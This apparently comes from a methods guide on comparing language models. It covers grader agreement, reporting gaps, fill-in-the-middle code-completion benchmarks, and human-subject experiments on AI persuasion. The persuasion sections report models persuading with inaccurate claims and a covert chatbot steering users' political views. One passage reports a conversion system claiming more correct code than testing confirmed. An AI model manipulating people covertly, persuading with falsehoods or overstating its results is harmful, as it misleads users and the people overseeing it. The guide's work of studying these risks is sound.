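The percentage of verdicts on which two graders agree can be misleading when nearly all answers deserve the same one. In Messing's safety test, 94% of the verdicts were "safe". Two graders who gave that verdict at random 94% of the time would agree on about 89% of answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

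κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the graders agreed on 90% of answers, kappa would be only 0.11, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A high kappa doesn't rule out favouritism, because two graders can share a bias.

Using several graders helps if their biases differ. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) assigns two judge models to each answer and never lets a model judge itself. If the two scores differ by more than one point, a third judge scores the answer and the median is used. But banning only self-judging gives each model a different set of judges. If one model is a strict judge, it lowers the other models' scores but never its own. A comparison is safer if the same judges grade every model and none of them belongs to the same family as a model being compared.

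The best remedy is often to check results directly instead of relying on opinion. When Grynets and colleagues tested 216 pieces of converted database code against a real Oracle database, they could confirm only 108 as correct, fewer than the conversion system had reported.

### Registering the comparison in advance

A tester who sees the results before settling on a prompt, grader or exclusion rule can choose the one that favours their preferred model, perhaps without noticing. Messing cites a study of language models used to label research data. In that study, deliberate choices of model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects. Choosing the best of many prompts by their scores on the test questions has a similar effect.

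Before testing, evaluators should publish a dated plan that names the main comparison, the models, the conditions, the numbers of questions and runs, the grading and exclusion rules, and any equivalence margin. They can still run further analyses, but the report should label these as exploratory.

For example, Starace's scaffold experiment departed from its plan in two ways, and the paper lists both. Starace had planned to switch reasoning on wherever possible but left it off for every model because costs in the pilot were unpredictable. Starace also did not run the planned test on held-out questions. The paper gives the results in three ways: with every failed run counted as wrong, without the runs affected by the software fault, and on only the questions that every combination of model and scaffold completed at least once. This lets readers see which conclusions depend on how failures are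 counted.

### What published evaluations leave out

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited published tests of language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. A language model sorted 112,303 records and kept 18,574 papers. For each paper, they subtracted the highest score on Epoch's index among the tested models from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. For example, a paper that tested GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was the leader has a gap of 12.63 points.

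The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers the researchers could score, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The abstract gives a median of 10.85. Starace quotes that figure as a finding about 4,766 papers, but 4,766 is the number of papers whose full text the researchers could read.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when their tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. The median gap rises to 14.84 points if they assume no delay and falls to 3.83 if they assume a year. In the 746 scored papers that gave a usable date, the median was 3.52 points, though these papers may not be typical. The direction of the gap is much more certain, since 10,341 papers tested only models behind the leader.

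This gap measures which models researchers tested, not how well they tested them. A careful comparison of two old models would have a large gap, and an unfair comparison that included the newest one might have none. The full texts are more informative about test conditions:

| Detail | Share of papers that state it, where it applies |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
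| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Use of tools | 5.6% |
| All applicable settings | 1.2% |

Leading journals do better on some details. In an audit of 159 medical papers from such journals, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, 96.9% gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 15.1% dealt with randomness. Missing details also make results hard to reproduce. Abbas and colleagues expect their versions of published tests to match the original scores within 5%, but say larger deviations are fairly common because authors omit settings such as the temperature.

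### What a report should state

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, mainly for papers about what a model can do. A comparison of models needs some additional information. The last column below is based on the titles of the checklist's items.

| Subject | What to report | In VERSIO-AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, access route, test dates, and any filters or substitute models | Mostly |
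| Conditions | Which were the same for every model, which differed, and why | Partly |
| Prompts | Full text, worked examples, and how the tester chose them | Strategy only |
| Scaffold | Name, version, tools and changed settings | Mostly |
| Budgets | Limits on tokens, time, money and attempts, and the amounts used | Partly |
| Elicitation effort | Prompts tried, hours and money spent on each model | No |
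| Failures and exclusions | Number and cause for each model, and scores with and without them | No |
| Raw outputs | Answers, logs and the mark for each question | No |
| Uncertainty | Paired difference and interval, groups of questions, runs, and agreement between graders | Runs only |
| Claim | The models, tasks and conditions that the conclusion covers | Yes |

Failing to report elicitation effort is the most serious omission in a comparison, because readers can't tell from the final prompts whether the search for one model's prompt was much longer. Conclusions can also be too broad. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. In the 500-question example, the results would support the claim that A probably beats B on questions like these, with this prompt and this grader.

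### Official guidance and limits on disclosure

Official guidance covers parts of this list. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, invited comments on the draft NIST AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's practices are voluntary. NIST's companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how to estimate accuracy beyond the fixed set of questions and how to separate the sources of variation.

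NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has published a best-practice document that doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a tester who follows it still has to decide whether a difference between two models is real. The document also doesn't cover testing agents, for which it refers readers to NIST's draft and a protocol from METR, among other sources.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to describe their safety evaluations in reports to the European Commission's AI Office. These reports can include details that a company would not publish, but outsiders can't use those details to check a public ranking.

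Shared file formats would make results easier to check, since anyone could rerun the statistics. According to *evalci*, general statistics packages don't directly read the output of common testing software such as HELM. Abbas and colleagues propose a shared database of trusted evaluation logs that records where each result came from.

Evaluators have good reason to keep some details secret, such as private questions that could end up in training data or logs from a hacking test that could help attackers. Other details are unavailable because companies hide their models' reasoning or system prompts. In either case, evaluators should state what is missing and who, if anyone, has checked it. They can usually release the marks from a secret test without the questions. For two models and independent questions, the four counts in the 500-question example are enough for a paired statistical test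 and don't reveal the questions' content.

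## A worked comparison of code completion

Code completion is a code editor feature that suggests what to write at the cursor. *Green AI* (2026) divides it into two kinds. In left-to-right completion, the model continues from the code before the cursor. In gap-filling, usually called fill-in-the-middle, the model's suggestion must fit between the code before the cursor and the code after it.

Writing a function from a description differs from code completion because there is often no surrounding code to fit. Repairing a repository also differs, because an agent can run commands and correct its mistakes over many steps, whereas a completion model normally gets one attempt and about a second to make it.

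### Why the two types of model need different inputs

Developers train many code models to fill gaps. To do this, they cut programs into three parts and move the middle to the end, with special markers to show where each part begins. When someone uses the model, the editor sends it the code before and after the gap, with the markers, and the model writes the middle.

Chat models are designed to take instructions, and their software wraps every input in a conversation template. *From Completion to Editing* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that this template conflicts with the gap markers, so testers usually describe the gap in words instead. The model may then add an explanation or repeat some surrounding code.

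This function has one line missing:

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        # missing line
            total += n
    return total
```

The missing line is `if n % 2 == 0:`, and a test checks that the function returns 6 for the list 1, 2, 4. Suppose model A writes the right line but also repeats the next one:

```python
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
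```

With this in the gap, the function adds every even number twice and returns 12. Model B writes two lines that are correct as they stand:

```python
        is_even = n % 2 == 0
        if is_even:
```

Most testers cut the output before running it, and the result depends on how they do it:

| Cutting rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Fails | Passes |
| Keep only the first line | Passes | Fails |
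| Remove lines that repeat the code after the gap | Passes | Passes |

Both models solved the problem, but each of the first two rules marks one of them wrong. The third rule can also go wrong if it compares characters instead of whole lines. If the answer is `max(a, b)` and the code after the gap starts with a closing bracket, the rule deletes a bracket that the answer needs.

Real benchmarks have this problem too. Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025) note in *From Output to Evaluation* that HumanEval Infilling, a benchmark of short Python functions, keeps only one line of output for one-line gaps. One of their models filled such a gap with five correct lines, but the benchmark would have kept only one and marked the answer wrong.

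### How formats and cutting rules change rankings

*Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFIM, a benchmark of 17,720 gaps in four programming languages, and tested 15 models on it with five prompt formats. An earlier study had used markers for models trained with them and a written instruction for the others. With those formats, InCoder-6B would score 25.2% on SAFIM's missing code blocks and CodeGen-16B would score 15.2%. But CodeGen-16B scored 25.9% when the prompt gave the code after the gap first and the code before it last, so that the model could fill the gap by continuing the text.

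The order matters even for models trained with markers. CodeLLaMa-13B scored 10.2% with the preceding code first and 41.4% with the following code first.

Gong and colleagues also wrote a cutting rule that follows the grammar of the programming language. For a missing block, it drops lines from the end of the output until the rest is a complete block that fits the program. This raised CodeLLaMa-13B's score from 16.4% to 41.4% and InCoder-6B's only from 21.8% to 25.2%, which reversed their order. The rule requires information about what kind of code is missing. That information often wouldn't be available in an editor, so programmers might see worse suggestions than these scores imply.

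*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with eight formats on 1,640 gaps at random places in short Python programs. In half of the formats, the model had to begin by repeating some of the code before the gap and end by repeating some of the code after it. Software then removed the repeated parts.

| Format | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B |
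|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code before the gap, then code after it | 56.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% | 16.9% |
| The same, with repetition and removal | 73.0% | 62.0% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| Placeholder in the gap, with repetition and removal | 70.5% | 60.9% | 25.9% | 53.4% |
| Best of the eight formats | 73.0% | 67.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first of the nine models with the first format, fifth with the second and last with the third. Without the repetition, most errors were formatting faults or duplicated code rather than faulty logic. The scores in the bottom row are slightly too high, as the best of several test scores usually is.

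Cutting can help one model and hurt another. Ahmad and colleagues tested the chat version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B before and after tuning it on about a million gap-filling examples. On one-line gaps, cutting raised the untuned model's score from 47.1% to 53.3% but lowered the tuned model's from 91.6% to 88.7%. Cutting helped both models on gaps that could start or end in the middle of a line.

*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of seven code models, using gap markers for both. On SAFIM, scores rose with model size for the three original DeepSeek-Coder models (47.5%, 60.3% and 64.3%) but fell with size for the tuned versions (26.8%, 23.6% and 11.0%). In a sample of the middle-sized model's failures, unnecessary code accounted for 10% before tuning and 58% after it. The tuned versions generally did better at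 left-to-right completion from a description in a comment. Tuning can therefore make the markers work badly, but the tuned models may still be able to fill gaps in another format.

Zhang and colleagues tried such a format, called search-and-replace, in which the model first copies the lines around the gap and then writes a new version of them. On ExecRepoBench, which runs tests on code from whole repositories, Qwen3-Coder scored 52.1% and Claude 4 Sonnet 61.2% when each model had the best of three worded prompts. With search-and-replace, Qwen3-Coder scored 79.1% and Claude 4 Sonnet 67.1%. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Coder. They report that they have built the format into that series, so part of the gain may come from training on it.

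The same study compares a marker model and a chat model from one family. On ExecRepoBench, the original DeepSeek-V3 scored 36.5% with markers, and the chat version scored 61.8% with search-and-replace. On CrossCodeEval, the marker version led by 61.9% to 56.1% in how often it reproduced the original code exactly. Exact matching penalises correct code that differs from the original, so the first result is better evidence of which model fills gaps correctly. But search-and-replace also lets a model change the lines around the gap, which a marker model can't do.

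### Passing tests and helping programmers

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with categories based on more than a billion interactions with code completion tools. Language models wrote its 1,800 tasks, and people checked them. GPT-5.5 passed the hidden tests 43.5% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 40.5%.

The researchers gave all the models identically worded instructions, which they chose after finding that the format could change scores significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 passed only 9.9% of the time in C#, so it must have averaged 46.6% in the other five languages. DeepSeek's scores varied by only 9.4 points between languages, so it can't have averaged more than about 45.2% in those five. Claude therefore ranks behind DeepSeek overall only because of its C# score.

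Kumarappan and colleagues interpret this as a real weakness in C#. A formatting fault is also plausible, because another model, Mistral Medium 3.5, had a similarity to the reference solutions of 0.74 in Java but 0.00 in C#, a closely related language. Reading the raw outputs should show which explanation is right.

A language model also scored each completion for relevance and helpfulness. Mistral Medium 3.5 came first, with 9.22 out of 10, although it was sixth on the tests. GPT-5.5, the leader on the tests, got 6.11. The model's scores agreed fairly well with people's ratings of 450 completions. A suggestion with one wrong detail fails its tests but may still save typing. It may also take the programmer an hour to debug, and neither measure includes that time.

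### Comparisons with working programmers

Chi and colleagues had programmers choose between models during their own work. Their editor extension, Copilot Arena, showed two suggestions, one above the other, in random order. Users pressed Tab to accept the top one, pressed Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or kept typing. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

DeepSeek Coder, which used gap markers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model, ranked highest. The rankings barely correlated with those from three static coding benchmarks (coefficients between −0.15 and 0.10). These correlations are rough because they cover at most ten models, but benchmark scores would have been a poor guide to what these users preferred.

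Users chose the top suggestion 86% of the time. The random order keeps this habit from favouring any model, but the habit still makes real differences between models look smaller. By the published ratings, the best model would beat the worst in only about 55% of votes. If 72% of votes went to the top suggestion automatically and the rest were real choices, the best model would win about 70% of the real choices. The true share of automatic votes is unknown, and users took a median of six seconds even to choose the top suggestion.

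The extension waited until both suggestions were ready, so neither model gained from being faster. Users voted less often for either model when a pair was slower, and Chi and colleagues reduced the median delay from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by choosing faster pairs more often. They also ran DeepSeek Coder through its chat interface instead of with markers, and its rating fell only from 0.07 to 0.06. The second rating had an interval from −0.04 to 0.15, so the model could still have dropped a few places.

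Companies more often measure the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports a rate of about 30% for JetBrains' editors. Of the suggestions that still fit the code by the time they are ready, these editors show only a third. Choosing which suggestions to show can change the rate a lot. Suppose an editor shows 1,000 suggestions and users accept 300. If a filter hides 400 of them, including 20 that users would have accepted, the rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though users accept 20 fewer suggestions.

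*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites evidence that acceptance also varies with the editor and the time of day. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) points out that people sometimes accept poor code or reject useful code because of its style. A better measure is how much accepted code people keep. *Smart Paste* (2025) reports that developers at Google kept only 54% of the characters they accepted from ordinary code completion.

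Randomised trials make the groups of users comparable, but a difference between the groups can still have several causes. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) describes a trial in which a new model had about the same acceptance rate as the old one, but 9.6% more accepted lines per user and a 39.0% shorter median delay. The extra lines could come from better suggestions, faster ones or both.

GitHub Copilot's developers ran one trial that changed only the model and another that also changed the editor software. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that the new model alone cut the average time to display by 10.82%. In the control group, users dismissed 2.41% of suggestions that appeared as grey text at the cursor and 6.89% of those displayed in other ways. A model whose suggestions more often appear as grey text could therefore have fewer dismissals without writing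 better code.

### A procedure for a marker model and a chat model

Suppose a company wants to compare a model that uses gap markers with a chat model. Each stage below supports a different claim.

1. Collect tasks from repositories that neither model has seen, such as private code. Assign each whole repository to either a development set or a test set. Delete whole lines in some places and parts of lines in others, and keep a gap only if the repository's tests fail when it is empty. The results will support claims about code of this kind.
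2. Use the development set to choose a format for each model from the same number of candidates. For the marker model, try both orders of the surrounding code, each with and without extracts from related files. For the chat model, try a worded request, a placeholder, repetition with removal, and search-and-replace limited to the gap. Both models should get the same surrounding code. This supports the claim that each model had the best of four formats, though not its best possible one.
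3. Write one cutting rule that removes explanations and whole lines repeated from the surrounding code. Have programmers check 100 development outputs from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, for needed code that the rule deleted and repeated code that it left. If it makes more mistakes with one model, revise it and check new outputs. Then freeze the formats and the rule. Scores without cutting support a claim about the raw output, and scores with cutting support one about the code that each model can write.
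4. Run both models on the test set and compare them gap by gap, treating each repository as a group. This shows which model fills more gaps correctly when time doesn't matter.
5. Score the same answers again with limits of half a second, one second and two seconds, and count late answers as failures. This shows which model does better in an editor that waits that long.
6. Run a blind trial in which software picks a model at random for each coding session. Show one suggestion at a time, with the same display rules and length limits for both models, and hold back the faster model's suggestions to match the slower one's delays. Count the accepted characters that remain after 30 minutes, per hour of coding. This shows whose code programmers keep more of at equal speed. A second trial with natural delays shows which model is more useful in that editor.

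The stages can favour different models. Suppose the chat model fills 62% of the gaps correctly and the marker model 58%, but only 70% of the chat model's correct answers arrive within a second, compared with 98% of the marker model's. With a one-second limit, the marker model fills 57% of the gaps correctly and the chat model 43%. The company should use the marker model for suggestions at the cursor, and could use the chat model where programmers are willing to wait.

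## A worked comparison of persuasive writing

A tester can check a code completion by running it, but there is no equivalent check for persuasive writing, because whether a text persuades depends on its readers as well as its words. An argument for a higher minimum wage may win over one reader, irritate another and have no effect on a third who already agreed, so testers can't define a correct answer in advance. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues argue in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) that a benchmark without human participants can't measure persuasiveness reliably.

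Testers have four measures to choose from:

- Changed attitudes are the usual measure. People say how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, and the tester works out how far a model's text moved the average.
- Changed behaviour means that people do something, such as signing a petition or giving money.
- Ratings record people's impressions, such as how convincing a text seemed or how much they learned from it.
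- A model judge's verdict needs no people. A language model reads two texts and picks the more persuasive one.

### What the cheaper measures predict

Model judges are the cheapest option but have so far performed poorly. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of messages, only one of which had persuaded its reader. The model picked the successful message 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models may do better, but they may also respond to the wrong things. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found that people are swayed more by new content and assertive language, while models are swayed more by text that stays close to the topic and has certain surface formatting.

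A judge trained on real changes of attitude is more useful. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained one on 56,283 conversations for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). At each turn, it chose the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This made open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial models only 0.6 points more. They suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been too alike for the choice to matter much. A judge comparing leading models would have to make similarly fine distinctions.

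People's ratings can predict attitude change well. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models argued for real petitions. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, people's average rating of how much they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support for the petition, but at −0.15 with the effect on signing it.

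Attitude change was a poor guide to behaviour, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the effects on support and on signing. With only fifteen data points, the margin of error is wide, roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. A second experiment gives a more concrete reason to doubt that attitude change predicts behaviour. Of eight persuasion strategies, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. A charity choosing a model to write its appeals should therefore measure donations.

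### The standard experiment

Participants first rate how much they agree with a policy. Software then assigns each of them at random to model A, model B or a control group, which might discuss a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone rates their agreement again. Suppose all three groups started with the same average agreement and ended at 58 for A, 56 for B and 48 for the control group. A's effect is 10 points and B's is 8. The study needs the control group to show that either model persuades anyone, but not to rank the models, because the control group's average cancels out when B's effect is subtracted from A's.

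The experiment should cover many issues and both sides of each, since a model may argue one side better than the other. A follow-up weeks or months later shows how much of the change in opinion lasts.

The instruction to persuade is one of the test conditions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models told to argue a side moved people 10.6 percentage points further than models left to discuss the topic naturally. Without that instruction, the experiment would mostly measure which side a model leans towards and how strongly.

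Even a well-run experiment of this kind only measures what happens once a persuasive conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against the participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group after one openly persuasive conversation. In 40% of cases, the covert chatbot had no occasion to mention the subject. A model that is more persuasive in the standard experiment could therefore have less influence in everyday use than a model that raises the subject more often.

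### Model size, prompting and further training

The single-message study tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults in 2024. The models wrote 720 messages of about 200 words, three per model on each of ten issues. Twenty-two of the models were open, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers gave them all the same instruction-following training. The other two were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo.

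A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Larger models persuaded more, but with sharply diminishing returns. Neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, and the best-fitting curve predicted that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than a point over one with 300 billion. The advantage of size largely disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for whether messages were legible, on topic and on the intended side of the argument, as the leading models' messages always were.

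The *Science* study used conversations, which moved people about 3 points more than single messages from the same models. It collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Because the researchers varied several things at once, they could estimate separate effects:

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | +1.59 points |
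| Ten times the compute, open models with identical further training | +1.83 points |
| Ten times the compute, models with their developers' own further training | +0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85) |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.29 points |
| A trained judge that picks each reply, open Llama models | +2.32 points |
| The same, commercial models | +0.63 points |
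| Training Llama models to imitate the most persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) |
| Information about the participant | +0.43 points |

The abstract reports that post-training, meaning any training after the first stage, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, but the judge's average gain was 32% for the Llama models, which started from an effect of 7.3 points, and 6% for the commercial models, which started from 9.8. The abstract's 27% for prompting is the increase from the basic prompt, at 8.34 points, to the facts-and-evidence prompt, at 10.60.

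Versions of the same released model can differ in persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.76 points and the August 2024 version by 8.62, although the two are thought to be the same size. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both thought to be much larger, scored between them, at 10.51 and 9.05. The gap between the two GPT-4o versions is bigger than the estimated gain from ten times the compute, and a tester who reports only "GPT-4o" leaves out which version produced the result.

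An open model's score at release may also understate what users can achieve with it. With the trained judge, the small Llama 3.1 8B became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Rankings that depend on the prompt

The facts-and-evidence prompt doesn't help every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the second, each model argued against the participant's existing view on immigration or the minimum wage. The table shows how many more people, in percentage points, took the model's side than in the control group:

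| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to persuade | 17.4 | 20.4 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| Request to use facts and evidence | 20.3 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 13.7 |
| Both prompts together | 18.7 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-5 falls from first place to last when the prompt changes. Each combination of model and prompt had about 600 conversations, so the gap between two models has a standard error of a little over 2 points. Chance could explain GPT-5's 3-point lead over Claude with the plain prompt, but not Claude's 9-point lead with the other prompt. GPT-4.1 also did worse with the facts-and-evidence prompt in the first experiment.

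Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that Claude models are the most persuasive, which is true when results are averaged over these two prompts. If each model gets its better prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are equally persuasive. One possible explanation for GPT-5's drop is that, with the plain prompt, it unusually often urged people to take some action. Such appeals were associated with larger changes in attitude, whereas citing sources and numbers was not. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the appeals may not have caused the changes.

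*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive, but every model in the attitude experiments had the facts-and-evidence prompt. Given the results for GPT-5, that ranking may not hold under a plain prompt.

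### What to hold constant

Message length can affect how persuasive a model is in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the same models with and without limits on length and speed, based on how debaters write. Without limits, the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly. When they were limited to about 55 words and delayed by 92 seconds, they were 4.2 points less persuasive. Length and speed changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A tester should fix the length when comparing models for leaflets or text messages, where space is limited, but not for a chatbot with no length limit, because choosing a good length is part of the skill being tested.

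Fixing the length takes some work, because models follow word limits loosely. The researchers reset each model's target every day with the formula

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the desired average, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the data already collected. If the desired average is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data, its new target is (51 − 24)/0.6 = 45 words.

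A comparison should usually not restrict the number of factual claims, because making claims seems to be much of how models persuade. The limits on length and speed cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Comparing models at an equal number of claims shows which one persuades more per claim. That may be useful to a researcher studying how persuasion works, but someone assessing a model's danger needs to know its whole effect.

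Evaluators have more reason to disagree about accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when prompted for facts and 78% of the time otherwise, even though the facts prompt was more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A safety evaluator would still count a model that persuades with invented statistics as persuasive, and arguably as more dangerous, while a health agency would count such a text as a failure however many minds it changed. Both can use the same experiment if the tester reports the share of false claims alongside the persuasive effect. An agency that would check its texts before publishing should test the corrected versions.

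Access to personal data is a test condition, so every model should get the same data or none, but what a model does with the data is part of its capability. Tailoring messages with this data seems to bring only a small benefit on average. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for tailored GPT-4 messages, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for tailoring either. The *Science* study could detect its 0.43-point gain only because its sample was so large.

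Refusals have been rare in these experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le report one, by Claude, in their second experiment and none in their first. As in other tests, refusals count against a product but not against a model's ability. Either way, participants who received a refusal must stay in the analysis. If a model refuses mainly when people are hostile to its argument, dropping those people leaves it with an easier audience than its rival's. If a product moves people by 10 points when it complies, but refuses a fifth of the time and has no effect when it does, its average effect is 8 points.

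Finally, all participants should get the same information about whether the writer is an AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues didn't tell people whether their partner was human, which suits a study of covert campaigns. A study of public chatbots should tell them, because users of those chatbots already know. The researchers cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive, so the choice may not affect the results much. But if participants aren't told, they may recognise one model's text as AI writing and not another's, so the tester should ask them afterwards who they think wrote it.

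### How many people the comparison needs

In a test with an answer key, both models can answer the same question. In a persuasion experiment, someone whose mind model A has just changed is no longer a fresh reader for model B on that issue. Each model therefore needs its own group of people, and the variances of the two groups add up. Miller's formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ then becomes

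n = 2 × 7.85 × SD² / δ²

where n is the number of people per group and SD is the standard deviation of their answers. With an SD of 20 points, detecting a 5-point effect against a control group takes 2 × 7.85 × 400 / 25 ≈ 250 people per group. Detecting a 1-point difference between two models takes 6,280 per model. An experiment can therefore easily be large enough to show that both models persuade and far too small to show which persuades more.

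Asking for people's attitudes beforehand makes an SD of 20 more realistic. Suppose answers have an SD of 28, and the answers before and after correlate at 0.7. Adjusting for the first answer reduces the SD to 28 × √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 20. Without that adjustment, the 1-point comparison would need about 12,300 people per model.

The formula also shows that some null results are weak evidence of no difference. Detecting the 0.43-point benefit of personal data would take about 34,000 people per group. The single-message study randomly assigned only about 350 people to each of the smaller models, including Qwen1.5-7B, and about 2,400 to each commercial one. Even with an SD of 20, it would probably have missed a 2-point advantage for Claude 3 Opus over Qwen1.5-7B.

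Adding readers doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing only a few messages per model. In that study, the effects of messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points after accounting for differences between models and issues. With 30 messages per model, that variation adds a standard error of about 0.9 points to the measured gap between two models. Generating a new message for each reader avoids this problem.

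A late follow-up can show whether effects last, but it's a poor way to rank models. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again after a median of ten months, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A 3-point lead that shrank in proportion would be about 0.4 points, and detecting it would take nearly 40,000 people per model.

### A complete procedure

A persuasion experiment changes what people believe, sometimes with false information, so its design has to protect them as well as produce a fair result. A comparison of two models could run as follows:

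1. Choose at least 20 political issues on which opinion is divided, and leave out medical decisions and imminent elections. Have each model argue each side equally often, so that the experiment doesn't push thousands of people in one direction.
2. Get approval from an ethics committee, and publish the plan, including the smallest difference that would matter and the number of people needed to detect it.
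3. Pilot both models with a plain prompt and a facts-and-evidence prompt. Check for refusals, threats and invented personal stories, and settle the rules on length. Then freeze the prompts.
4. Ask for consent in plain words. Tell people that an AI will try to change their mind on a political issue, that some of what it writes may be false, and that they can stop at any point and still be paid. Only the name of the model needs to stay hidden. A study that has to conceal the AI's involvement needs separate approval for that.
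5. Measure attitudes with several questions, then assign people at random to one of the models, with one of the two prompts, or to a conversation about a neutral topic.
6. Measure attitudes again. If the claim concerns behaviour, also offer a real choice with low stakes, such as giving part of a small bonus to charity.
7. Extract the factual claims from each conversation and check them. The automatic checker in the *Science* study gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, so people should review the claims it flags and a sample of those it passes.
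8. Debrief everyone as soon as the checks are done, within a day if possible. Explain the purpose, name the model, and give the best arguments for the other side. List each false claim that this participant read, with the correct information and a source. A general warning is not enough, because participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it wrote was false. In the most persuasive conditions of the *Science* study, the average conversation contained about seven inaccurate claims.
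9. Ask whether people now think each of those claims is true, and explain again where the correction didn't work. Let them withdraw their data, and keep the transcripts private, since they may contain personal details and others could use them to train more persuasive models.
10. Compare the models with everyone in the group to which they were assigned. Report the gap for each prompt separately, with the number of claims, the share that were false, the refusals and the length of the texts.
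11. Measure attitudes again after a month. This will show what remains after the corrections, which is less than the models would have achieved without them. Delaying the debriefing would give a cleaner measure, but it would leave people believing false claims for a month.
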